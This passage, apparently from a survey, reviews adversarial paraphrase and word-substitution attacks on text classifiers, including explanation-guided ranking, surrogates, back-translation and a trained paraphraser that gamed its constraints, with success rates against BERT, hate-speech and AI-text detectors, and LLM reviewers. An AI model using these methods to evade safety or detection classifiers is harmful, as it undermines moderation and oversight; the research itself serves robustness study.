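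That comparison is less controlled than the others. The unranked attack changed 6.9% of the words and the ranked one 13.8%, so the amount of rewriting differed as well as the order. Dirkson and colleagues take the lower figure to mean that the unranked attacks needed fewer changes. It could also mean that those attacks succeeded only on names that were easy to attack.

| Attack | Data | Success, ranked | Success, random | Words changed |
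|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | MR | 86.6% | 20.6% | Same share in both versions |
| Zhu and colleagues | MR | 39.3% | 30.1% | Under 10% in both versions |
| Maheshwary and colleagues | IMDB | 96.4% | 90.5% | More in the random version |
| Dirkson and colleagues | News text | 37.3% | 9.5% | Fewer in the random version |

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from how many words the random version may change. Suppose a 20-word sentence has two words that matter, and replacing either one flips the label. A perfect ranking puts them first, so the attack succeeds after one change. An attack that replaces $k$ random words hits at least one of the two with probability

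$$1 - \binom{18}{k} \Big/ \binom{20}{k}.$$

If two words in a twenty-word sentence are important, the chance that a random choice includes at least one of them is 28% for three words, 76% for ten and 100% for all twenty. The random version of TextFooler could change only about three words in a typical MR sentence, so it usually missed the important ones. The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues can keep changing words until it reaches them, so a poor order leads to extra changes to the text but makes only a few attacks fail.

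The position of the important words also matters. Dirkson and colleagues found that the changes that fooled BERT were mostly within a word or two of the name, and that a single change was enough in more than 75% of cases. Most of a sentence is therefore irrelevant to any one name, so most random changes have no effect. But many words in a long review express the opinion, so even random changes will often alter some of them.

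The small gap for LimeAttack is more surprising, because that attack has the tightest limit of all. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which means a single word in an 18-word sentence. Three things probably narrow the gap:

- The ranking is weak. LIME gets only one altered copy per word in the text, and only a label for each copy, which may be the same nearly every time.
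- The budget is generous. With 50 synonyms for each of 18 words, there are at most 900 single replacements, so an attacker with 1,000 queries could try nearly all of them in any order.
- Many sentences resist any one-word change. Zhu and colleagues ran TextFooler under the same 10% limit, with access to probabilities and no limit on queries, and it flipped just 46.5% of BERT's predictions on MR. Even an excellent ranking has little room to improve on 30%.

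Ranking should therefore help most when the attacker can change only a few words or send only a few queries. Someone who wants a convincing paraphrase can change only a few words, because each change risks losing the meaning. The share of words changed may show how much the ranking helps better than the success rate does, since two attacks can have almost the same success rate even when one changes twice as many words.

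### Explanations and other rankings

Random order is a weak baseline. An attacker who sees the classifier's probabilities can rank words by how much deleting each one changes them, so an explanation is useful to that attacker only if it gives a better ranking or takes less computation.

Choosing words with an explanation method doesn't seem to work much better than choosing them by deletion. In a version of their attack that uses probabilities, Zhu and colleagues replaced deletion with LIME and tested both on MR. BERT scored 8.2% with deletion and 8.1% with LIME. The paper labels these figures as success rates, but they only make sense as accuracy after the attack. Deletion changed slightly fewer words, 16.3% compared with 17.4%. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, likewise found that several ranking methods performed alike. They also pointed out that papers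 often change the set of allowed replacements along with the search method, which makes it hard to tell which change improved the results.

The choice of explanation method also makes little difference when the attacker sees only labels. With a small budget, LimeAttack succeeded against a convolutional network on 49.9% of MR sentences using LIME, 49.7% using SHAP and 50.1% using a decision tree in place of LIME's linear model. With a much larger budget, SHAP and the decision tree did better than LIME by about two percentage points. SHAP's advantage with words that support the same prediction may require more queries than most attackers can make.

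One reason for the similarity may be that all these methods measure a word's contribution, not what the attacker gains by replacing it. Maheshwary and colleagues address this by ranking words by the product of two scores. The first is an attention weight from a separate network. The second is a replacement score. To compute it, the program tries synonyms for the word, groups the resulting sentences by similarity, and queries the victim with one sentence from each group. The replacement score is the largest drop in the correct label's probability.

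On IMDB, the replacement score alone gave a success rate of 95.3% and changed 8.0% of the words, while attention alone gave 94.0% and changed 9.3%. On Yelp, the replacement score alone had a slightly lower success rate than attention alone, 90.2% compared with 91.0%, but again changed fewer words. Combining the two scores worked best on all three datasets. These results slightly favour measuring the effect of actual replacements, but the comparison puts explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage because the attention weights came from a model other than the victim.

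If an explanation is about as good as a deletion ranking, its value to an attacker who sees probabilities is the number of queries that deletion takes, which is one per word. TextFooler's averages against BERT give an idea of the saving:

| Data | Average words | Average queries | Share spent on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 166 | 12% |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 18% |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 19% |

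Most of the queries test synonyms, and an explanation doesn't replace those. Ranking the words takes a larger share of the queries when the model is easier to fool. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, TextFooler needed only 524 queries, so ranking made up 41% of them.

The direct saving is even smaller for an attacker who sees only labels. Without a limit on queries, LimeAttack flipped 47.6% of BERT's predictions on MR, about the same as TextFooler, but it needed 821 queries on average compared with 51. It used only about 18 of the 821 to compute the LIME explanation and the rest to search without probabilities to show whether a change was helping. A published explanation would save those 18 queries, and any larger benefit would have to come from its being more accurate than LIME can be with so few answers. It could well be more accurate, since a service can compute explanations from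 its own probabilities with thousands of samples. But in all of these experiments the attacker computed the ranking, so none of them measures the benefit of being given a better one.

### Attacks that explain the victim

Several attacks run standard explanation tools on the model they target. *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats* (Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara, 2025) comes closest to an attack based on a displayed rationale. It uses LIME, SHAP and Captum, a library of explanation methods, to find the influential words, then gets a synonym that fits the sentence from a small language model. It tests the attack on BERT and two similar models, with data that includes SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes.

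They report a score that combines the success rate with the share of words changed. Their formula involves logarithms and a sigmoid function, but it simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{success rate}}{1 + q},$$

where $q$ is the geometric mean of the share of words changed in each text (with natural logarithms). Since $q$ is at most 1, even changing every word would only halve the score. LIME's average score was 0.111, Captum's 0.090 and SHAP's 0.068. The average success rate for LIME must therefore lie between 11% and 22%, and for SHAP between 7% and 14%.

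These rates are far below TextFooler's, probably because the attack requests only one synonym per word, while TextFooler tests up to 50. Among the language models, Qwen2.5-7B produced the texts closest in meaning to the originals and had the lowest attack score, 0.077.

LIME's lead over SHAP doesn't necessarily mean it gives better explanations. LIME scores whole words, but SHAP and Captum can score fragments of words, and the attack then replaced only the fragment. The result may be a misspelling or a non-word instead of a synonym. Captum also didn't work on one of the three victim models, so its average covers only the other two.

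Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Language Deception*, applied SHAP to large language models, with the aim of forcing a particular wrong answer. To push a text from class $A$ to class $B$, they rank each word $w$ by

$$\Delta S(w) = S_A(w) - S_B(w),$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are its SHAP values for the two classes. The best words to replace support $A$ and count against $B$. One news article about school funding in New York contained the word "state", with a value of 0.021 for world news and −0.019 for business. Replacing it with "commonwealth" moved the article from world news to business, according to GPT-4o-mini.

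The refinement makes no difference for a classifier that only chooses between positive and negative. The two probabilities sum to 1, so a word that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Then $S_B = -S_A$ and $\Delta S = 2S_A$, which ranks words in the same order as $S_A$. The refinement could matter for services that predict star ratings or include a neutral class.

To explain GPT-4o-mini without access to its weights, Gniewkowski and colleagues asked it to answer with a digit for each class, altered the text, and read the probability of each digit from the API. They ranked words by importance in advance, using 100 other articles, so the ranking reflects which words matter on average and not which matter in the text under attack. When they replaced words with synonyms and counted any wrong answer as a success, they succeeded on 7.7% of English news articles with GPT-4o-mini, 7.4%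 with the open model OpenChat and 2.3% with BERT. On Polish Wikipedia articles, the rates for GPT-4o-mini and OpenChat were below 0.5%. The attack required a similarity of at least 95% between the original and the altered text, which rules out many replacements. The models also classified the articles by topic, and a text usually has more words that support its topic than words that support an opinion.

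The available sentiment figures for large language models are older. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues ran LimeAttack on 100 MR sentences with 100 queries each. It succeeded on 61% with GPT-3 and 25% with the version of ChatGPT available at the time, which had classified 92% correctly before the attack. LIME again ranked the words using the attacked model's own answers. There is no random-order comparison for these models, so it is unclear how much LIME contributed. Later models may also behave quite differently.

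### Using the marked words in other ways

An attacker can also keep the influential words and rewrite everything else. *NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) used LIME or integrated gradients to find the words that influenced the victim's prediction, and trained the language model GPT-2 to write new text from those words and a label. To attack, it gave GPT-2 the words with the opposite label. On hate speech, people judged 67% of the LIME-based texts and 73% of the gradient-based ones to be natural, compared with 53% of TextFooler's. But the LIME-based texts fooled the victim only 30% of the time and the gradient-based ones only 21%, compared with 69% for TextFooler's.

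GPT-2 doesn't get the original text, so what it writes can have a different meaning. The results are still useful for comparing explanation methods. Integrated gradients require access to the model's weights and LIME doesn't, yet LIME produced more successful attacks on hate speech and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (31% compared with 27%). With 150 texts per method, the second difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that using the model's weights helped.

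In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) instead explained the victim model's mistakes. They ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on texts it hadn't seen in training and used LIME to find the word most responsible for each wrong prediction. They then put that word in front of texts the model classified correctly. Adding "enjoy" before "not only unfunny, but downright repellent" changed the prediction to positive. Adding "strain" changed 1,511 predictions on SST-2 from positive to negative. The word has little to do with a film's quality, but it occurs in 70 negative and only 36 positive training examples.

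This isn't paraphrasing, and adding a word can change the opinion. For instance, putting "enjoy" in front of "but it could have been worse" arguably makes the text positive. Bayer and colleagues chose not to report a success rate because they consider it a poor guide to quality. But the method finds words from *outside* a review that would push the prediction the other way, which the rationale for a single review can't show. An attacker who can read the explanations for many reviews could compile a list of such words and favour paraphrases that contain them. To reword praise, for example, they might look for a natural way to include "strain".

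Such lists may work on more than one model. On SST-2, texts that fooled the original DistilBERT every time also fooled most other models that Bayer and colleagues trained on the same data. A second DistilBERT classified 19% of these texts correctly, BERT 34% and RoBERTa 62%. Bayer and colleagues attribute this to biases in the training data that all the models learn.

### Borrowing an explanation from a surrogate

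If models trained on similar data rely on similar words, an attacker may not need the victim's explanation. In *Explain2Attack*, Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020) tested this by training a select-then-predict model on one set of reviews and attacking a classifier trained on another. They discarded the predictor and ranked words by the selector's scores. The rest of the attack closely follows TextFooler.

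To attack BERT on IMDB, Explain2Attack trained its selector on Yelp reviews. The attack reduced accuracy to 11.3%, compared with 11.9% for TextFooler, and used an average of 874 queries instead of 981. TextFooler needs about 215 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review by deletion, which leaves about 766 for testing synonyms. Explain2Attack ranks words with a surrogate instead, so all 874 of its queries went to testing synonyms. Because the surrogate's ranking was less accurate, testing took about 108 more queries, which cancelled about half of the saving. On the short sentences of MR, Explain2Attack saved no queries against BERT.

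The less accurate ranking also led Explain2Attack to change more words than TextFooler in all eight combinations of victim and dataset, by 14% to 57%. It changed 22 words per IMDB review on average, compared with 18.7 for TextFooler. Hossam and colleagues present its lower number of queries *per changed word* as an advantage, but an attack can lower that number just by changing more words. They also report results only for the surrogate dataset that worked best for each victim, which a real attacker might not be able to identify in advance.

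Similar success rates don't prove that the surrogate ranked words well, because an attack that can change many words may succeed in any order. The ablation by Maheshwary and colleagues is a better test because it includes random order as a comparison. They took attention weights from a network trained on Yelp when the victim was trained on IMDB, and vice versa. On IMDB, ranking by attention alone instead of at random raised the success rate from 90.5% to 94.0% and cut the share of words changed from 13.3% to 9.3%. The full ranking, which also used the victim's outputs, cut that share to 7.5%, so the surrogate provided roughly two thirds of the reduction. Strangely, the attention-only version used more queries than random order (851 compared with 508), although computing the weights required none.

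Knowledge of which words to change seems to transfer between models better than the altered text does. Jin and colleagues gave other models IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one model, and the other models still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. An attacker can therefore learn much from a surrogate model about where to make changes, but still needs to test the changes on the victim model.

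Chiramal and Soh use a surrogate model to create texts meant to fool other models, and their results vary widely by model. They used LIME to explain the surrogate's prediction for a negative text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", and generated 12 versions by replacing one word. Eleven fooled BERT, four fooled Funnel, one fooled RoBERTa and none fooled DistilBERT. The version with "short stability" later fooled three target models, though one of them gave the wrong label a probability of only 50.2%. They tried only a few texts and report no success rate for a whole dataset, so their experiments show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

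### Human attackers

People can use explanations to guide their own rewriting. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to fool a classifier that detects when a character in a story gets hurt. Some contractors had an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a text that fooled the classifier, compared with 20 minutes without it. After the researchers retrained the classifier on earlier attacks, the averages rose to 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it.

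The tool saved 35% of the time before the retraining and 41% after it. It is unclear how much of this came from the highlighting, because the suggestions may have been just as useful. The contractors also had more freedom than someone paraphrasing a review, since they could change the story as much as they liked if it still included an injury and the classifier missed it. Still, a person who sees the highlighted words has an advantage over a program, because they can think of rewordings that aren't in any list of synonyms and can tell whether the meaning has changed.

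### Whether explanations register the change

The attacks so far use an explanation of the text before it is changed. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) attack a text until the label flips, then compare the explanations of the two versions. Since a small change to the text changed the model's prediction, a faithful explanation should change too. If it stays much the same, the explanation method has probably missed whatever caused the flip. They call this responsiveness to the attack adversarial sensitivity and propose it as a test of faithfulness.

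In the earlier example, "an absolute delight to watch" became "simply a treat to look at" and the prediction flipped to negative. A sensitive explanation of the new sentence would give the ending much less weight and might mark "drags" as the main reason for the negative label, while an insensitive one would still mark the ending. With insensitive explanations, an attacker who gets a new rationale after every query and uses it to decide what to change next would keep returning to words they have already neutralised.

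Sensitivity alone can't establish faithfulness, because a method that assigned scores at random would produce a different explanation every time and look highly sensitive. The choice of attack may also affect the result. TextFooler finds its words by deletion, so the texts it flips are disproportionately ones where deletion identified the right words. A test based on those texts could favour explanation methods that work similarly.

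## Experiments on back-translation and other paraphrasing

Most researchers who attack classifiers with paraphrases reword the text wherever they can, so their results show how well paraphrasing works without a rationale or other explanation to guide it. Plain back-translation changes a sentiment classifier's prediction for roughly 14% to 26% of texts. Attacks that use the classifier's responses to find better paraphrases can change it for 85% or more.

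### Pivot paraphrases and replacement rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, tested the pivot method described earlier, using Portuguese and French as pivots. They attacked fastText, a simple model whose features are single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on Rotten Tomatoes and attacked it on sentences from IMDB reviews. They call a successful paraphrase a semantically equivalent adversary.

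To set the minimum score, they asked people whether pairs of sentences meant the same and chose the value that best separated the pairs that did from those that didn't. It was 0.0008, so a paraphrase could pass even if back-translation was 1,250 times less likely to produce it than to reproduce the original sentence. The minimum can be this low because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a few uncommon words reduce it sharply.

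The main test used 100 sentences that fastText had classified correctly. For each, the program submitted its highest-scoring adversary, and at least ten people rated how close it was in meaning to the original, from 1 to 5. An attack counted as a success only if the median rating was 4 or higher. The program succeeded on 26% of the sentences. People who wrote their own paraphrases, with ten tries each and immediate feedback from the classifier, succeeded on 25%. When people picked the best of the program's top five adversaries, the rate rose to 33%, so the program's score did not always rank the best paraphrase first.

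The program and the people tended to succeed on different sentences. The program's paraphrases differed from the originals by 9 characters on average, and the people's by 43. The program changed the classifier's prediction by turning "They are so easy to love" into "They're so easy to love", which none of the people had thought of. A person succeeded by turning "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point", which is too large a change for the translation models to have produced.

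Ribeiro and colleagues then turned successful paraphrases into find-and-replace rules. Their program finds the shortest run of words that differs between the original and the paraphrase, and makes a rule from it, sometimes adding a neighbouring word or a part of speech. It keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it produces pass the similarity threshold, and then selects a set of rules that fool the classifier on different sentences. These are some of the rules for sentiment:

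| Replace | With | Correct predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | "was" | 4% |
| "movie" | "film" | 2% |
| "film" | "movie" | 1% |
| "this" | "that" | 1% |

In the published examples, changing "movie" to "film" makes the classifier label negative reviews as positive, and the reverse change makes it label positive reviews as negative. The classifier had apparently learned that "film" is the more favourable word. An attacker who relies on a rationale can miss such changes. In "Excellent film", a short rationale would almost certainly mark "excellent", but changing "film" was enough to flip the label. LIME or SHAP might give "film" a small positive score, but a service that showed only the top few words would omit it. Such a slight change can presumably flip only predictions with a small margin, but for those texts the easiest paraphrase may be to change a word outside the rationale.

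Twenty-six people with training in machine learning or language processing also wrote up to ten rules each. Their rules flipped 3.3% of correct predictions. The program's rules that these same people accepted as preserving meaning flipped 10.9%, and the two sets together flipped 12.5%. An attacker with such a list can try it on any new review without ranking the words or seeing an explanation. But building the list takes many queries, and even a good list leaves almost 90% of predictions unchanged.

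### Back-translation compared with controlled paraphrases

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, by Iyyer and colleagues, has the most direct test of back-translation on sentiment. It compares ordinary back-translation through Czech with SCPN, a program that lets the user choose the structure of the new sentence. The user supplies a template, the top two levels of a parse tree, such as a prepositional phrase followed by a noun phrase and a verb phrase. One network fills in the rest of the tree, and another writes a sentence to fit it. With that template, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", which made the classifier predict the wrong sentiment.

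SCPN was trained on more than 50 million English sentences paired with their back-translations, so the two methods draw on similar paraphrases. The main difference is that SCPN can be made to use a structure that back-translation would rarely produce.

Iyyer and colleagues attacked a recurrent network with 83.1% accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They generated ten paraphrases per sentence with each method and counted a sentence as broken if the network classified the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. Back-translation broke 20.2% of the sentences and SCPN broke 41.8%. These are percentages of all sentences, including those the network originally misclassified. If its accuracy on these sentences was also about 83%, the attack success rates among sentences it originally classified correctly were roughly 24% and 50%.

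They also asked people to label 100 of the successful paraphrases from each method. The label matched the original for 68.1% of the back-translations and 77.1% of SCPN's paraphrases. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that back-translation found a valid attack for about 14% of sentences and SCPN for about 32%.

Back-translation broke fewer sentences because its outputs stay close to the input. In a separate test, 28.7% of back-translations had the same template as the original sentence. Most of the successful attacks changed only individual words, and one replaced "frailty" with "weakness" and "ruthlessness" with "recklessness". The ten most probable outputs are also likely to resemble one another, so they give the attacker far fewer than ten independent chances. Iyyer and colleagues tried a search method that forces the outputs to differ, but people judged 49% of the results not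 to be paraphrases.

Fewer of the successful back-translations were valid, even though staying close to the original should preserve the label. This is probably because a translation error can flip the prediction just as a good paraphrase can. People had found the two methods about equally reliable in general, rating 17.7% of back-translations and 18.3% of SCPN's outputs as not paraphrases. Both methods changed some predictions by changing the sentence's correct label, which happened for about 6% of all sentences with back-translation and 10% with SCPN. But back-translation found far fewer genuine attacks, so these errors made up a larger share of its successes. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, back-translation again changed the prediction for fewer examples (20.4% compared with 33.8%), but slightly more of its attacks were valid (81.0% compared with 77.7%).

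SCPN's greater freedom also has a drawback, which is that its paraphrases can leave out content. One of its successful attacks was on a review that began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". The paraphrase kept the part about the natural, unforced style but left out "moody, heartbreaking". The paraphrase is still positive, but SCPN changed the classifier's prediction partly by deleting praise instead of rewording it.

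### Back-translation in other languages and tasks

*Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* tested back-translation on software that interprets spoken-style commands about alarms and the weather. The system was 87.1% accurate on ordinary commands but only 21% to 34% accurate on back-translated ones. The researchers kept only the paraphrases that had changed the system's prediction, removed the meaningless ones and labelled the rest by hand, so these figures don't show how often the attack succeeds.

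If every change had been a mistake, accuracy would have been zero, so in at least 21% to 34% of cases the new prediction was correct, usually because the paraphrase meant something else. For instance, translation can turn "cancel the alarm" into a different command, "pause the alarm". About a third of the successful back-translations of film reviews had also changed the label, so an attacker should expect a substantial share of apparent successes to be false.

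The pivot language also mattered. With the same company's translation system, accuracy was 21.4% for Spanish and 34.2% for Czech, so changed predictions were more often genuine mistakes with Spanish. Translating through Spanish tended to make small changes, such as adding "the" or turning "pause" into "pausing", while Czech led to more varied verbs. The researchers suggest this may be because Czech is less like English. A pivot closer to English may give an attacker fewer different wordings but more that keep the meaning.

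*destroR* attacked BanglaBERT, a model trained to label Bangla comments as positive, negative or neutral, by translating each text into English and back only once. This flipped 13.9% of predictions on the model's own dataset and 17.8% on YouTube comments. Some sentences came back unchanged, so their predictions could not flip. A separate paraphrasing program flipped about 13% of predictions on each dataset.

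The same researchers built an attack that ranks words by leave-one-out deletion and has a language model replace the important ones. It flipped 26% to 31% of BanglaBERT's predictions, though it could generate up to ten versions of each text. In a larger test on five models already trained on adversarial examples, its success rate fell to 0.2%. Back-translation still succeeded on 21.5% of texts, TextFooler on 32.1%, and BAE, another attack that replaces words using a language model, on 54.2%. The researchers blame the model that supplied the replacement words. Finding the important words apparently helped very little without good replacements. Nobody checked whether any of these attacks preserved the texts' meaning, and in at least one published example the paraphrase clearly didn't.

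Back-translation can also fail almost completely. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) translated machine-written texts from English into French, then German, and back to English, and only 2% escaped a detector of AI-generated text. Replacing individual words didn't help either, which suggests that the detector relied on features spread across the whole text. A short rationale would be of little use against such a classifier. Sentiment usually depends more on particular words, so this result is probably weak evidence about film reviews.

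### Rewriting phrases

PLAT, from Lei, Cao and colleagues, is the published method most similar to an attack that rewrites the spans in a rationale. It lists the phrases in the parse tree from the top down, excluding any whose subtree is more than four levels deep. It ranks the phrases by comprehensiveness, measured with blanks in place of the deleted words, and skips any phrase that overlaps one it has already rewritten. A new phrase can be at most three words longer than the old one and must pass the likelihood filter described earlier.

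Against BERT on Yelp reviews, which averaged 130 words, PLAT flipped 98.4% of correct predictions. Several other attacks came close, but they altered the text in different ways:

| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Share of words edited | Added grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 94.5% | 11% | 0.73 |
| PLAT | Phrases | 98.4% | 17% | 0.33 |
| MAYA | Words and phrases | 97.0% | 43% | 5.23 |
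| StyleAdv | The whole text | 90.1% | 96% | −0.64 |

StyleAdv rewrites the text in another style, such as that of the Bible or a tweet. It keeps almost none of the wording, but its output has fewer grammar errors than the original reviews. PLAT edits about 22 words in an average review and MAYA about 56, so filling gaps from the surrounding text seems to change a review much less than paraphrasing each phrase separately.

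People judged that 77.1% of PLAT's successful attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 53.5% for MAYA and 49.8% for CLARE, an attack that replaces, inserts and merges words. In the restaurant complaint quoted earlier, CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared", which counts as a success unless someone checks the meaning. After adjusting for attacks that changed the sentiment, PLAT's success rate is about 76% and MAYA's about 52%. Fewer than 40% of each program's successful attacks met the stricter standard of keeping the full meaning. In PLAT's case, one likely reason is that its language model works without the original phrase.

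These results don't show how much PLAT gains from attacking important phrases first. Lei, Cao and colleagues tried attacking single words instead of phrases, and tried several language models, but their ablation doesn't include attacking phrases in random order. The earlier results for single words suggest that order would affect the number of edits more than the success rate, since a 130-word review has many phrases to attack.

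### Training a paraphraser to fool the classifier

Instead of searching for a new paraphrase of every text, an attacker can train a paraphrasing program to produce wordings that the victim tends to misclassify. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, did this with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different outputs and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. They started from a version of the language model T5 that already paraphrased text. If $f(x)_y$ is the victim's probability for the correct label, the reward for a paraphrase $x'$ is

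$$r(x, x') = \max\big(0, \min(\alpha,\; \eta\,\delta(x,x')\,[f(x)_y - f(x')_y])\big).$$

The square brackets contain the drop in probability. The constant $\eta$ scales it and $\alpha$ caps it. The term $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 if it breaks any of them, so an invalid paraphrase earns nothing however well it fools the victim. The constraints are that:

- a separate model gives less than a 0.2 probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original;
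- the two texts have a similarity of at least 0.8;
- a language model rates the paraphrase as acceptable English;
- the lengths differ by no more than 30 characters; and
- the paraphrase doesn't add a word such as "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end.

The program doesn't learn from the raw reward. Training first subtracts the average reward for that text, $b(x)$, and a penalty for moving away from the original paraphraser:

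$$R(x, x') = r(x, x') - b(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new program's output probabilities have drifted from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Subtracting the average matters because some texts are easy to attack, and a paraphrase should get credit only for doing better than other paraphrases of the same text.

In the invented review of the two lead actors, the original probability of "positive" was 0.91. "Simply a treat to look at" lowered it to 0.44, a drop of 0.47, and "a real pleasure to see" lowered it to 0.84, a drop of 0.07. If $\eta$ is 1, the cap doesn't apply, and the average reward is 0.20, then the first paraphrase scores 0.27 and the second −0.13 before the drift penalty. Training makes wordings like the first more likely and those like the second less likely. "Almost too much to watch" caused the largest drop, 0.69,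 so it would earn the highest reward unless one of the constraints detected the change in meaning.

The paraphraser found ways around the constraints. The constraints on length and contrast words exist because early versions wrote very short sentences or softened a review by adding "nonetheless". During training it also put French words into English sentences, appended a phone number and wrote "fails to fail" in place of "fails". Roth and colleagues accept some of this behaviour as long as it stays limited, since automatic constraints only approximate human judgement.

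Training made the paraphraser far more effective. On Rotten Tomatoes sentences, with 48 paraphrases of each, the original paraphraser's most probable outputs fooled the victim classifier 14.5% of the time. After training, the rate was 85.5%, and an average of 19.6 of the 48 paraphrases succeeded. Under the same constraints, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% of sentences with an average of 52 queries. The strongest search-based attack succeeded on 93.9% but needed 976 queries.

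Before training, picking words partly at random had a success rate of 30.6%, twice that of taking the 48 most probable outputs. This supports the idea that the top outputs of a paraphraser or translator are too alike to make a good attack. After training, taking the most probable outputs worked better, presumably because they were now the ones that exploited the victim's weaknesses.

The figure of 48 queries excludes training, which queries the victim about every training text in every round, and again to update the average reward. The method therefore makes sense for attacking thousands of reviews but not for attacking one. The results also varied a lot between training runs, and Roth and colleagues report the best of three, chosen on a separate set of texts.

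People checked the labels only on a set of financial news sentences, where training had raised the success rate from 11.3% to 88.1%. They judged that 59% of the trained paraphraser's attacks kept the original label, compared with all of the untrained paraphraser's and 50% of the strongest search-based method's. Counting only attacks that kept the label, training raised the success rate from about 11% to 52%, which is roughly a fivefold increase instead of eightfold.

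A companion paper, *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024), uses gradients instead of trial and error, which requires access to the victim classifier's weights. Gradients normally can't pass through generated text because the paraphraser has to choose one word at each position. This paraphraser instead gives the classifier a weighted average of the numerical representations of all possible words, so training can trace how small changes to that average affect the prediction. A language detector discourages the paraphraser from rewriting a German review in English.

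The results for sentiment differ mainly in how much each attack learned from the victim:

| Method | Texts | Paraphrases tried | Success rate | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One back-translation | Bangla comments | 1 | 14–18% | Not checked |
| Back-translation through Czech | SST sentences | 10 | about 24% | 68% |
| SCPN | SST sentences | 10 | about 50% | 77% |
| Untrained T5 paraphraser | Rotten Tomatoes | 48 | 15–31% | 100% on financial news |
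| Trained T5 paraphraser | Rotten Tomatoes | 48 | 86% | 59% on financial news |
| PLAT | Yelp reviews | Up to 5,000 per phrase | 98% | 77% |

The first four methods generate paraphrases without any information from the victim and use the victim only to check them. PLAT keeps each change that helps and builds on it, and the trained paraphraser has learned from thousands of earlier attempts. A rationale should help most with methods like the first four, because the last two already get much of the same information from the victim's probabilities.

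### Paraphrases written by large language models

Recent attacks that paraphrase whole sentences do much better than back-translation did in 2018, though they were tested on other tasks. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares sentence paraphrasing with TextFooler on three hate-speech detectors. Paraphrasing succeeded on 80% to 92% of texts with only 14 to 20 queries, while TextFooler succeeded on 77% to 93% with 240 to 444. The paraphrases were much less similar to the originals, scoring 0.52 to 0.57 compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for TextFooler, where 1 means identical. Some of that gap is unavoidable when every word can change, but some of it could be due to lost meaning.

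Ranking the words of a 100-word text by deleting each one in turn would take at least five times as many queries as the whole paraphrasing attack. A displayed rationale would require no extra queries, but it could save at most a dozen or so.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared a language model with human attackers. They trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, to tell true accounts of people's experiences from invented ones. Llama 3.3 and several hundred people then tried to change the classifier's label by rewriting accounts. They had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one. The classifier had labelled all the original accounts correctly with at least 80% confidence.

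Overall, the people flipped 52% of the labels and Llama 54%. But Llama made 90.6% of the invented accounts look true and only 4.2% of the true accounts look invented, while the people succeeded just over half the time in both directions. Pfründer and colleagues attribute this to generic changes that Llama makes to any text, which the classifier happens to associate with truth. People instead targeted cues to deception.

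This is a good reason to report success rates separately for each label, which few attack papers on sentiment do. Llama might have similar tendencies when paraphrasing reviews. If it tended to make complaints more polite, for example, it would turn negative predictions positive more easily than the reverse. An explanation could help the attacker more in the harder direction, but this is a guess, since nobody in this experiment saw an explanation.

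Llama also kept the meaning better than people did. Independent raters judged how realistically each rewritten account followed from a three-sentence summary of the original. The people's versions scored lower than the originals, so Pfründer and colleagues excluded the worst 24% of the people's versions, but had no reason to exclude any of Llama's. Because the summaries were so short, this check would miss changes to smaller details.

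### Language models as the classifier

Large language models can classify text without special training, and paraphrasing affects them too. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on science questions when the questions were reworded. In the worst case, Mistral-7B dropped from 84% to 74%, so it changed at least 12% of its correct answers to wrong ones. That rate is slightly below the success rate of a single back-translation against BanglaBERT.

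Other models have this problem too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers 34 models and six benchmarks, and most of the models did worse on paraphrased questions. Larger models are usually more consistent, according to *RoParQ* (2025), but they still give different answers to some rewordings of the same question. None of these paraphrases was designed to fool a model, so an attacker who can try many of them should succeed more often. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), for instance, researchers raised the scores that language models gave scientific papers by paraphrasing only the abstracts.

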